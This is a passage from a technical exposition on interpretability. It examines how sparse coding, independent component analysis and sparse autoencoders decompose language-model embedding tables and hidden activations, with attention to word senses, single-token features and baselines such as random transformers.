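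## What does a sparse code of the embedding table reveal?

The single vector for "bank" has to cover both the financial and the river meanings, and it also reflects the word's grammar and spelling. If training adds these parts together, it may be possible to separate them again. Sparse coding attempts this for a whole embedding table by looking for a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that almost any embedding in the table is a sum of just a few of them. If each direction stands for something recognisable, such as finance or the first letter "b", then the few directions used for a token describe what its embedding contains.

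### From a vector to a short list

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, write the vector $v_w$ of a word $w$ as

$$v_w=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{w,j}A_j+\eta_w .$$

The $A_j$ are the dictionary's $m$ directions, each of length 1. The coefficient $\alpha_{w,j}$ is the amount of direction $j$ in the vector, and $\eta_w$ is the part left over. Each word has at most $k$ nonzero coefficients. Sparse coding chooses the directions and coefficients together to minimize the sum of $\|\eta_w\|^2$ over all words. With $k=1$, this is a form of clustering, and a larger $k$ means a word can belong to several groups at once.

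A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does the same job. Sparse coding searches for the coefficients of each vector separately, whereas an SAE computes them with one learned formula, the encoder. A second formula, the decoder, then rebuilds the vector. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives them as

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

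Here $x$ is the original vector, $\hat x$ the rebuilt one and $\sigma$ a function such as ReLU. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction. There are usually many more features than numbers in $x$. A common loss, which *Latent Terms* (2026) uses, is

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_1 .$$

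The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second adds up the feature strengths, so a larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features. Some SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features.

Both methods compute the code from the embedding, so the code can't contain information that the embedding lacks. It usually contains less, because it leaves out part of the embedding. Like the embedding, the code for "bank" is the same in every sentence. A sparse code can therefore only make the context statistics in the embedding table easier to read.

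A sparse code isn't necessarily informative. A dictionary with one direction per token could rebuild every embedding perfectly from a single feature, even if the table were random, because the dictionary would just be a copy of the table. Arora and colleagues therefore use far fewer directions than words, so words have to share them.

### Why an ambiguous word is a weighted sum

Arora and colleagues study word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe. They model a text as having a slowly changing topic, represented by a vector $c$, and assume that the probability of a word $w$ with vector $v_w$ is proportional to $e^{c\cdot v_w}$. From this they derive that a word's vector is approximately a linear transformation of the average of the vectors of the words around it, over all its occurrences.

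An average over occurrences can be split by sense. If $f_1$ occurrences of a word have one sense and $f_2$ have another, then

$$v_w\approx\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_1}+\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_2},$$

where $v_{s_1}$ and $v_{s_2}$ are the vectors that the senses would have if they were separate words.

Arora and colleagues tested the first step by fitting the linear transformation on two thirds of the words and using it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining third from their contexts. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 to 0.96.

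They tested the weighted sum by creating ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the corpus, and trained vectors for the invented words. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine between the trained GloVe vectors and the predicted sums was 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 percent of the vocabulary, it was 0.77. For real ambiguous words, they estimated the sense vectors from WordNet's definitions and example sentences. The average cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76. With three senses and vectors of 300 numbers, a random vector would reach about 0.1.

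These tests used word vectors rather than a language model's embedding table, but the direct path gives a similar result early in training. The tokens that follow "bank" are a mixture of those that follow each of its senses, so the first update to its embedding is the sum of the updates that the senses would receive as separate tokens. Later updates also depend on the model's own predictions, which don't add up in this way, so the weighted sum is at best an approximation for a trained language model.

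### Recovering two senses and losing one

Suppose that "spring" means the season in 80 of 100 uses and a metal coil in the other 20, and that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0) for seasons, (0, 1, 0) for machinery and (0, 0, 1) for music. If the two sense vectors match the first two directions, the vector of "spring" is (0.8, 0.2, 0). If the code can use two directions, only seasons and machinery reconstruct this vector exactly. Their coefficients, 0.8 and 0.2, are the frequencies of the two senses.

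This works only if the dictionary already contains the right directions. A single vector can be split in infinitely many ways, so the directions have to come from other words that also need them, such as "winter" for the first direction and "brakes" for the second.

Real embeddings also contain parts that no sense explains. Suppose such a part adds 0.1 in the music direction, making the vector (0.8, 0.2, 0.1). Seasons and machinery are still the best pair, with an error of 0.1. But if only 2 uses in 100 refer to the coil, the vector is (0.98, 0.02, 0.1). Seasons and machinery then leave an error of 0.1, while seasons and music leave only 0.02, so the code omits the rare machinery sense and includes a false music sense.

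The penalty in the SAE's loss has a similar effect. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a component of size $c$ gets the strength $f$ that minimises $(c-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is $c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.1$, the components 0.8, 0.2 and 0.02 become 0.75, 0.15 and 0. A small enough $\lambda$ would recover the rare sense, but it would also strengthen the false one.

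In a real dictionary, some directions match a vector by chance. Arora and colleagues used about 2,000 directions for vectors of 300 numbers. If a word's vector has length 1 and an unexplained part of length 0.5, the best match for that part among 2,000 unrelated directions would have a coefficient of about 0.1. A sense that accounts for less than a tenth of the word's uses would be hard to distinguish from a chance match.

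Arora and colleagues allow at most five directions per word. They found that with more, the code often adds directions that don't correspond to any sense of the word. Even with five, the last one or two are often wrong. For example, the five directions for "tie" lie near words for clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches, cables and opera singers, and the researchers count the opera singer direction as a mistake.

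They also tested the codes on 200 ambiguous words. For each word, the method had to pick out the true senses from a list of 20, each described by eight related words. When it chose four senses per word, it found 75 percent of the true ones, and 65 percent of its choices were correct. Non-native English speakers performed similarly. The codes come only from the vectors, so the vectors must record much of the variety in a word's contexts.

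### Components of input tables

Researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors before SAEs became popular for language models. Faruqui and colleagues used it in 2015 to produce word representations for language tasks, and the 2018 method SPINE learned sparse features from GloVe and word2vec vectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) counts work on embeddings among the forerunners of the SAEs now trained on hidden activations.

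Independent component analysis (ICA) splits an embedding table into components without training an SAE. It first rescales the table so that it varies equally in every direction. Then it rotates the axes until the values along each one are as far as possible from a bell curve. An axis that mixes many unrelated properties has values close to a bell curve, while an axis for royalty would have values near zero for almost every token and large values for a few. ICA can't find more components than there are numbers in each vector, so it can't give each of thousands of topics its own direction.

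ICA of word2vec-style vectors produces axes that people can often interpret. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023), "ferrari" has high values on one axis for cars and on another for Italian things. Musil and Mareček used a word intruder test in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), in which people or language models look for the word that doesn't belong with a component's top words. They conclude that most components represent features of meaning. However, the components are only approximately independent, and *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) examines the relations that remain between them.

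In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied the method to the input tables of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and labelled the components by hand. In the Qwen table, "king" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also has strong components for women and for the letter "q". The strongest components of "king" include one for the letter "k" but none for men. "Actress" and "actor" differ in a similar way. So the vector from "king" to "queen" encodes more than gender, including some spelling, which may be one reason analogies in embedding tables are only approximate.

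In GPT-2's table, the five strongest components of "bank" include banks and mortgages, rooms or places, groups or teams, and the letter "b", but none relates to rivers. We would expect this if the river sense is rare in the training text. However, Liu and Han list only these five, so there may be a weaker component for rivers. Their labels for the components are also working descriptions, not definitions.

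### Large dictionaries for output tables

Unlike ICA, an SAE can have more directions, or features, than each vector has numbers. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the output tables of eight models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The SAEs had 32 times as many features as each vector had numbers, with 256 active per token, and explained 83 to 89 percent of the variance.

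That is a high share of the variance, but only weak evidence that the table is organised, because 256 features per token is a lot. The dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B has 65,536 features, and the model's vectors have 2,048 numbers. For random vectors of that length, the best-matching 256 of 65,536 random directions would already explain more than half of the variance. Training the directions would raise this further, since the dictionary contains about a quarter as many numbers as the table.

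Comparisons with simpler methods are more informative. He and colleagues used each method to rebuild the output rows and then estimated how much higher the model scores one token than another. They counted an estimate as successful if it favoured the right token and was off by less than half the true difference. The success rates over 8,009 comparisons in six models were as follows.

| Method | Success rate |
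|---|---|
| SAE | 76.5% |
| Combination of the 128 nearest rows | 62.6% |
| 65,536 cluster centres, 256 per token | 58.8% |
| 256 principal components | 25.2% |

Principal components do badly largely because every token has to use the same 256 directions. The cluster centres are a fairer comparison because each token can use its own 256, as in the SAE. The SAE has more directions to choose from in most of the models, but for Qwen3.5-2B both methods have 65,536, and the SAE still succeeded in 78.0 percent of comparisons, compared with 59.6 percent for the cluster centres. Part of the SAE's advantage may come from its training, which also penalised errors in the score of the model's most probable token.

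He and colleagues also trained several SAEs on the Qwen3.5-2B table from different random starting values. For a given comparison of two tokens, they collected the related tokens that two SAEs agreed on. A third SAE found 72 to 75 percent of these tokens, while a method based on nearest neighbours found 43 to 49 percent. A random table shouldn't produce such agreement. The exact boundaries between features were less reliable than the grouping of tokens, since the tokens of one feature in one SAE were sometimes spread over several features in another.

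The same SAEs can show how a model uses one output embedding for several senses. Let $z_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the code for "bug", $d_i$ the feature's direction and $h$ the final hidden state. Feature $i$ adds $z_i\,(h\cdot d_i)$ to the score of "bug". The strengths $z_i$ are fixed, but $h$ depends on the text, so features related to software contribute more to the score in a text about software, and features related to insects contribute more in a text about animals.

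He and colleagues then predicted the sense of 20 ambiguous words from these contributions, using eight features per sense. Average accuracy in Qwen3.5-2B was 89.9 percent, compared with 40.8 percent when they shuffled the sense labels during feature selection and 95.8 percent for a simple probe on the whole hidden state. All the information about the current sense comes from the hidden state here, and the output embedding provides directions that can respond to either sense. The test also lacks a control with random directions, which might separate the senses fairly well too. The match between the features' top tokens and the senses of "bug" is better evidence that the row combines both senses.

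### Features over the course of training

In *Learning to Read Out*, the same group (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to training checkpoints. They fitted one dictionary per model to the output table at 32 points in training, for three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. Each token has a single set of feature strengths for all the checkpoints, while each feature's direction can change between checkpoints. A feature can also switch on or off for a token as its direction vector grows or shrinks. This lets researchers follow a feature through training, which would be difficult with separately trained SAEs. The dictionaries explained 81 to 92 percent of the variance.

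In the Pythia models, the features changed most between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training. To find out what the rows contained by then, He and colleagues trained linear probes on them without the dictionary. The probes predicted 35 broad WordNet categories, such as animals, for held-out tokens. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from 50 percent (chance) to 87 percent by the end of training. All 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through. From step 512, the median was also higher than for probes given only properties such as a token's frequency and length. The early timing fits the rise that Yao and colleagues saw in their model's input table.

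He and colleagues also tested whether a few features determine a particular prediction, using verb agreement. For example, a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They scored hidden states from an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B with the dictionary's version of the final output table, which chose the right verb form in 90.0 percent of cases. Removing the eight features that contributed most lowered accuracy to 48.7 percent, about chance. Accuracy was 93.8 percent when they kept only those eight, and 93.1 percent when they instead removed eight comparable random features. They chose the features on one half of the examples and tested them on the other, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the effect.

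The experiment provides causal evidence about the rebuilt table, but it pairs early hidden states with a late table, which never happens in the model. The result also depends on how the hidden states and the table are aligned. The actual final table gave the right form in 92.5 percent of cases, but only 56.6 percent after it was rotated to match the early table as closely as possible. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the trained model relies on the same eight features.

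### How much a dictionary can miss

An embedding table contains far less data than SAEs are normally trained on. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows and Qwen 3.5 2B's has 248,320, and collecting more text would not add rows to either. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) were trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, and those in Gemma Scope, a public collection, on 4 to 16 billion each, according to Liu and Han.

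The dictionary has 65,536 features, so the Qwen table has fewer than four rows per feature. Each row uses 256 features, so the average feature appears in about 970 rows, but features for rare topics may appear in only a few. Some of these features may encode individual rows instead of a property that several rows share. Testing the dictionary on tokens left out of its training would show whether this happens. *Learning to Read Out* reports good results on checkpoints left out of training, but those checkpoints contain the same tokens.

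The choice of sparsity is also partly arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that accuracy fell smoothly as the codes became sparser, and treats this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into features. If the same holds for embedding tables, we shouldn't interpret the number of features in a token's code as the number of properties its embedding contains.

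Interpretable features may play no part in the model's computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs achieved broadly similar quality scores on trained transformers and on ones with random weights. Random transformers still process real text, so their activations can reflect patterns in that text. The equivalent check for an embedding table is to train the same SAE on random vectors.

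A dictionary built from an embedding table can help read hidden states. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built one with 16,000 concepts from the output table of Gemma 3 4B and used it to classify texts from the model's activations. The dictionary retained 92 to 100 percent of the above-chance accuracy of an SAE trained on those activations. Its concepts are types of token, so none stands for "sports article", and a classifier has to add up many of them. Successful classification shows only that the hidden states contain the information, not that the model uses the dictionary's directions.

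To test whether a model uses the information in its embeddings, researchers have to change them. Kozlowski and colleagues did this when they moved words along their antonym scales and measured the model's answers. Researchers could do the same with a sparse code of an input table, for example by removing the finance feature from "bank" and checking whether the model still predicts words about loans.

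The part of the table that a dictionary fails to rebuild can affect predictions more than its size suggests. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He and colleagues replaced each model's output table with the rebuilt one and checked whether the most probable token stayed the same. For Gemma-4-E2B, doubling both the size of the dictionary and the number of active features raised the explained variance from 71 to 83 percent but lowered the share of cases with the same top token from 62 to 33 percent. For Qwen3.5-9B, a dictionary that explained 86 percent of the variance preserved the top token in 90 percent of cases.

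A missing feature is therefore not evidence that the embedding lacks the property. A better test of whether the embedding of "bank" contains anything about rivers would be to train a probe on other words that appear near "river" and apply it to "bank".

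## How much of a sparse autoencoder trained on activations is token identity?

A token's embedding row is the same in every sentence, so its sparse code can't show whether "bank" means a riverbank or a lender. Most SAEs, however, are trained on hidden activations, the residual-stream vectors after one of the layers, which also depend on the earlier words. Such an SAE could have a feature for rivers that is active at "bank" in a text about rivers but not in one about loans. It could also have features for things that no single token stands for, such as a paragraph's topic.

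Yet many features of these SAEs fire on one token wherever it occurs. In the earlier toy example, attention changed the vector at "bank" from (2, 2) to (1, 3) after "river" and to (3, 1) after "savings". Each result is the original (2, 2) plus a context part, (−1, 1) or (1, −1). Each result has a squared length of 10, and (2, 2) accounts for 8 of it. A feature that adds (2, 2) at every "bank" therefore removes 80 percent of the squared error without using the context.

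Features for common tokens have a further advantage, because training minimises the average error over all positions. Suppose "the" makes up 5 percent of the text and a feature for it removes 8 units of squared error each time. That lowers the average error by 0.4 units. A feature that removes 2 units at each position in passages on river ecology, which make up 0.1 percent of the text, lowers the average by 0.002 units, or 200 times less.

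Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs can recover known features from artificial data. They built 100-dimensional vectors, each the sum of about 20 directions drawn from a set of 3,200 random ones. Some directions occurred thousands of times as often as others. They tested four SAE designs, with the right number of features and the right sparsity. The SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance, but three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

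### Taking the token out of the reconstruction

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, compared the hidden activation at the end of each of 38,000 prompts with the vectors that the same layer produces for single tokens with no text before them. In every model and layer they tested, the activation had a very high cosine similarity with at least one of these vectors, and the vector for the prompt's last token was often nearly the closest.

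We should expect fairly high cosines partly because hidden activations tend to share a common offset. It is more informative that the last token's vector comes so near the top. In the 2024 post that introduced their method, Dooms and Wilhelm also point out that a model predicts much less well from these approximations. So the current token accounts for much of the activation's size, but the smaller remainder matters a great deal for prediction.

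They then examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. They estimated that 35 to 45 percent of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent mainly reconstruct common token pairs. In layer 8, 24 percent of the features did not respond to any token on its own.

Their solution is to give the decoder the token's share for free. With $a$ for the activation, $t$ for the current token and $f(a)$ for the feature strengths, the rebuilt activation is

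$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(a)+b_{\text{dec}}+W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

The last term is a learned vector that the SAE looks up for each token, regardless of context. The encoder works as before, but a feature that only identifies the token now adds little to the reconstruction.

Each lookup vector starts as half of the activation the model produces for the token without context. The encoder's starting weights are also halved, so the two parts together roughly reproduce the input. The result is a second embedding table, which contains each token's original embedding plus whatever the layers add to it when the token has no context. The post suggests that this table could be more useful than the original for tracing how a model computes its answers.

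In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, SAEs with a lookup table rebuilt the activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, with about 25 percent fewer active features. Across the layers tested, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality six to ten times as fast. Dooms and Wilhelm also replaced activations in Pythia-1.4B with rebuilt ones and measured how much the model's loss rose. The lookup table reduced the increase from 7.6 to 4.5 percent at layer 12, from 8.1 to 5.5 percent at layer 16 and from 15.5 to 12.1 percent at layer 20. The relative benefit shrinks with depth, as we would expect if later activations depend less on the current token, though these SAEs were trained only briefly.

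Part of the gain may come from size, because the lookup table triples the number of parameters in the GPT-2 SAEs. An ordinary SAE with as many parameters would be a fairer comparison. The table's vector also doesn't count as an active feature, but one uncounted vector can't account for a 25 percent reduction in active features when an SAE uses 30.

To see whether the features changed, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each SAE for complexity and consistency, without knowing which SAE each came from. A complexity of 1 means that a feature responds to single tokens, and 5 means that it tracks deep aspects of meaning. Consistency measures how reliably a feature follows its apparent pattern.

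| SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with lookup table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k with lookup table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

They warn that the sample is small. The new features are also still fairly local. The post lists about 25 features from a top-k SAE with a lookup table. One tracks a broad theme, movie storylines, but most of the others respond to parts of words or short patterns such as "shown that".

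Dooms and Wilhelm report that in their main comparison of reconstruction quality, they mistakenly left the standard SAE's lookup table untrained, at its starting values. The results therefore probably understate how much a lookup table can help standard SAEs. Even so, fewer than 5 percent of this SAE's features responded to any single token, and the same was true of the other SAEs with lookup tables. A fixed table of context-free activations was apparently enough to make single-token features unnecessary.

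### What a random transformer already provides

If many features only identify tokens, an SAE should find them even in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of each trained model and of three random versions. The first had the model's weights from before training, the second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third combined such random weights with the trained embeddings.

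They also included a control in which the trained model received a new random vector in place of the input embedding at every position. "Bank" then has a different vector each time it occurs, so nothing identifies the token.

To score a feature, a language model writes an explanation of the feature from texts that strongly activate it. The model is then given texts with some tokens highlighted and uses the explanation to judge whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The trained and random transformers had similar scores, both far from the control's.

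In the versions with random embeddings, each token's input vector only identifies the token, so neither the embeddings nor the layers contain anything learned from text. The SAEs were also large enough to have a separate feature for every token. They had 64 features for each dimension of the activation vector, or about 262,000 for Pythia-6.9B, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A feature that fires only on "bank" is easy to explain and check, so a set of such features would score well.

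Heap and colleagues consider two ways in which random layers could produce sparse activations. The first is that the layers preserve sparsity in the input. Suppose a vector is $x=Dz+\epsilon$, where $z$ has few large entries, the columns of $D$ are directions and $\epsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\epsilon .$$

The directions change, but the same sparse $z$ still describes the vector. The input to a language model is the extreme case, where $z$ is the token's one-hot vector and $D$ is the embedding table.

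Untrained attention mixes in other tokens almost evenly. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of only about 0.1, so the context adds little to the activation, and the current token still dominates it.

The second possibility is that random layers make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and Gaussian noise through a random feed-forward network. The sparse data was much easier to compress beforehand, but SAEs could compress the two outputs almost equally well. In a January 2026 revision of the paper, they also trained SAEs on GloVe word vectors and Pythia's embedding tables, and both became easier to compress after passing through a random network. They leave open which of the two effects explains the results for whole transformers.

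Features were generally tied more closely to single tokens in random models than in trained ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each token in its strongest examples and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, while in random models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth.

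Entropy is only a rough proxy for abstractness, because it was also consistently high in the control, where there was no meaning for features to capture. In the largest trained model, interpretability scores appeared to fall in later layers, where entropy was higher. Features that depend on more context may be harder to explain in a sentence, so selecting SAEs by interpretability score could favour those with more single-token features.

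The first version of the paper suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the more cautious revision, Heap and colleagues say that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have found such computations, but that their results don't show that SAEs miss them either. They now recommend comparing SAEs against strong baselines, such as random transformers, and developing measures of whether a feature matters to the model's computation.

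### Training features to outlast the token

A standard SAE treats every activation as a separate example, so it cannot use the fact that two vectors came from neighbouring words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) use this information in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They argue that the meaning of a text usually changes slowly, while grammar and word choice change from token to token.

Their SAE reserves 20 percent of its 16,000 features for high-level information. These features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the rest fill in what is missing. An extra loss applies only to the high-level features. If $z_t$ is their code at position $t$ and $s$ is cosine similarity, it is

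$$-\log\frac{e^{\,s(z_t,\;z_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{\,s(z_t,\;z^{(j)}_{t-1})}} ,$$

where the sum includes the matching pair and pairs with codes from other texts in the batch. (The full loss adds a mirror image of this term.) The code must therefore resemble that of the previous token more than it resembles codes from unrelated texts. Requiring similarity alone would allow the features to be the same everywhere.

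Bhalla and colleagues compared the temporal SAE with two other designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch. Matryoshka, like the temporal SAE, makes a first group of features reconstruct the activation alone, but it doesn't use the extra loss. On Gemma, all three explained 75 or 76 percent of the variance and had an interpretability score of 0.83. After correcting for how much the activations themselves changed, the largest jumps between neighbouring tokens averaged 0.10 for the temporal SAE's high-level features and 0.15 for Matryoshka's.

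The smoother features are expected because the loss rewards smoothness. As a more independent test, Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on the codes of exam questions. The temporal codes were clearly better for predicting a question's subject and for identifying which question a token came from, and little or no worse for predicting parts of speech. Identifying the question is close to what the extra loss trains, so the subject result is better evidence.

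The choice of comparison token also changes what the features capture. When Bhalla and colleagues contrasted each token in the Pythia texts with a random earlier token instead of the previous one, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 points and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, go further by averaging the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and using the SAE to compute one sparse code for the average. Suppose the activation at each position has a token part of length 1, unrelated to the token parts at other positions, and a topic part of length 0.5 that all positions share. Over 128 tokens, the average of the token parts has a length of about 0.09, while the topic part stays at 0.5.

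Their Mean-Chunk design reconstructs this average. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model processes separately, so details that appear in only one chunk help little. Joint-Chunk does both. Wang and colleagues trained all three on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, along with BatchTopK and temporal SAEs. All five had 65,536 features and trained on the same billion tokens.

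In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8 percent of Mean-Chunk's and 17.2 percent of BatchTopK's passed a test for a stable concept that surface wording couldn't explain. Another test used the codes to match two chunks of the same document that shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in the top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level designs.

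This kind of retrieval may not require contextual representations. Many words on the same topic already have similar input embeddings, so an average of those embeddings might also match a passage about lava with one about eruptions. Comparing against that baseline would show how much the layers add.

A test on backtracking, where a text describes abandoning one plan for another, is harder to pass with word topics alone. The word "wait" often signals backtracking, but it also appears in "Please wait by the entrance". Wang and colleagues rewrote passages to remove such cue words while keeping the change of plan. Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66 percent of the rewritten passages, compared with under 5 percent for either token-level SAE. The temporal SAE did best on the original passages, which contained several kinds of reasoning. Chunk-level codes can't show which word the plan changes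 at, so they complement token-level codes.

### Real parts of the activation, or products of the training objective?

There are good reasons to think single-token features describe something real. The residual stream starts as the token's embedding, and Rizwan and colleagues' probes could still identify the token well after the earliest layers. An SAE that didn't represent token identity would leave out a large part of those vectors. Features also became less tied to single tokens with depth in Heap and colleagues' trained models but not in their random ones, so the tie depends partly on the model as well as on how SAEs learn.

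In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features affect a model's output. They selected features whose direction closely matches one token's input embedding, removed each one wherever it was active and measured the model's score for that token. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE, the score fell significantly more than when they removed control features.

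Some of this drop in the Gemma models occurs because their embeddings are tied, meaning the same table is used for input and output. A direction that matches a token's embedding also adds to that token's output score, so removing it lowers the score even if no later layer uses it. But the effect remained significant in eight of nine comparisons with features that were similarly aligned with an embedding, and it appeared in 31 of 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output embeddings. A larger limitation is that, if the feature is active at "bank", the experiment measures how likely the model is to produce a second "bank". Measuring the effect on words such as "account" would show more about how the model uses the feature.

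The evidence that these features are products of the objective is that their number changes easily. Dooms and Wilhelm's lookup table made single-token features unnecessary in the SAE, and they almost disappeared, even though the activations in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small were unchanged. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of features for the same tokens in two families of SAEs trained on the same Gemma models. Removing a feature of one family disrupted later layers more than removing its counterpart in the other. If both families had found the model's own components, the effects should have been similar.

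Korznikov and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. They trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and required each feature direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. These and similar restricted SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But a cosine of 0.8 still leaves a lot of freedom, because in a space with thousands of dimensions such a direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting value. The restricted SAEs may therefore have learned a good deal, though the standard scores clearly don't measure how much.

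Estimates of how common single-token features are also depend on the definition. Only 364 of the 294,912 RES-JB features meet Cho and colleagues' main criteria, and 91 percent of those are in the first layer. With their loosest thresholds, 7,171 features qualify, or 2.4 percent, which is still far below Dooms and Wilhelm's 35 to 45 percent. (Cho and colleagues report 1.48 and 29.2 percent because they divide the counts for all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer.) They also require a feature's strongest activation to be well above its second strongest. As written, this would exclude a feature that fires equally strongly at every "bank".

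Both cases can be right. Token identity is a real and often large part of an activation, but the number of SAE features that represent it depends on the loss, dictionary size and token frequency. Counting single-token features therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's computation depends on the current token.

### An embedding row, its sparse code and the code of an activation

| | Embedding row | Sparse code of the row | Sparse code of an activation |
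|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on | The token | The token and the dictionary | The token, the text before it, the layer and the dictionary |
| Context it can reflect | Typical contexts in the training text | The same, except for what the code leaves out | Typical contexts and the particular text so far |
| Baseline | Random vectors | The same method applied to random vectors | The same method applied to a random transformer, and a lookup table of tokens without context |
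| Test on new cases | Tokens left out of a probe's training | Tokens left out of the dictionary's training | The same token in new texts, and new tokens in similar texts |
| Test of the model's use | Change the row | Remove one feature from the row | Change one feature at chosen positions |

A feature from a later layer may still depend only on the current token and not on its context. To check a supposed river feature, we can keep the token fixed and compare "bank" in texts about rivers with "bank" in texts about loans. If the feature is equally active in both, it adds no information beyond what an embedding could supply. For a topic feature, we can also keep the topic fixed and vary the tokens. Across a large corpus, the share of a feature's variance that the current token explains would measure how much the feature depends on token identity.

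In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat an explanation based only on a feature's strongest examples as weak evidence. A stronger test includes texts that look similar but lack the proposed property, such as a passage about a river trip that ends at a savings bank.

Testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention that changes nothing else. Replacing an activation with its rebuilt version also removes everything the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend adding only the difference between the new and old codes. If $h$ is the activation, $D$ the matrix of feature directions, and $z$ and $z'$ the codes before and after the change, the new activation is

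$$h'=h+D(z'-z).$$

The same formula works for an embedding row, but there the change affects every occurrence of the token. In an activation, researchers can remove the river feature from one occurrence of "bank" without changing the others.

Even a successful intervention may not show how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues in which changing an activation along one direction altered the model's answer through a previously inactive pathway. An intervention on a river feature would need a further check, such as whether it affects the layers that normally use the word "river" to predict what follows "bank".

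## Is learning an embedding the same process as feature learning elsewhere in a network?

"Feature learning" is the change in a network's internal representations during training. The term doesn't refer to the features of an SAE, which researchers extract from a trained network. Feature learning occurs when the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" move closer together, and also when a middle layer gradually separates texts about rivers from texts about loans. Gradient descent drives both changes, so they may follow the same rules.

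A network can fit its training data without learning features. If it is wide enough and its weights start large enough, tiny changes to many weights can add up to the right outputs while the internal representations barely move. The neural tangent kernel, a framework from 2018, describes this case. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the kernel is

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

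where $f(x)$ is the network's output and $\theta$ stands for all its weights. It measures how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. In the kernel regime, also called the lazy regime, $K$ hardly changes during training. Yao and colleagues contrast this with the feature-learning regime that small starting weights produce, which is the one they study.

### How the starting scale decides

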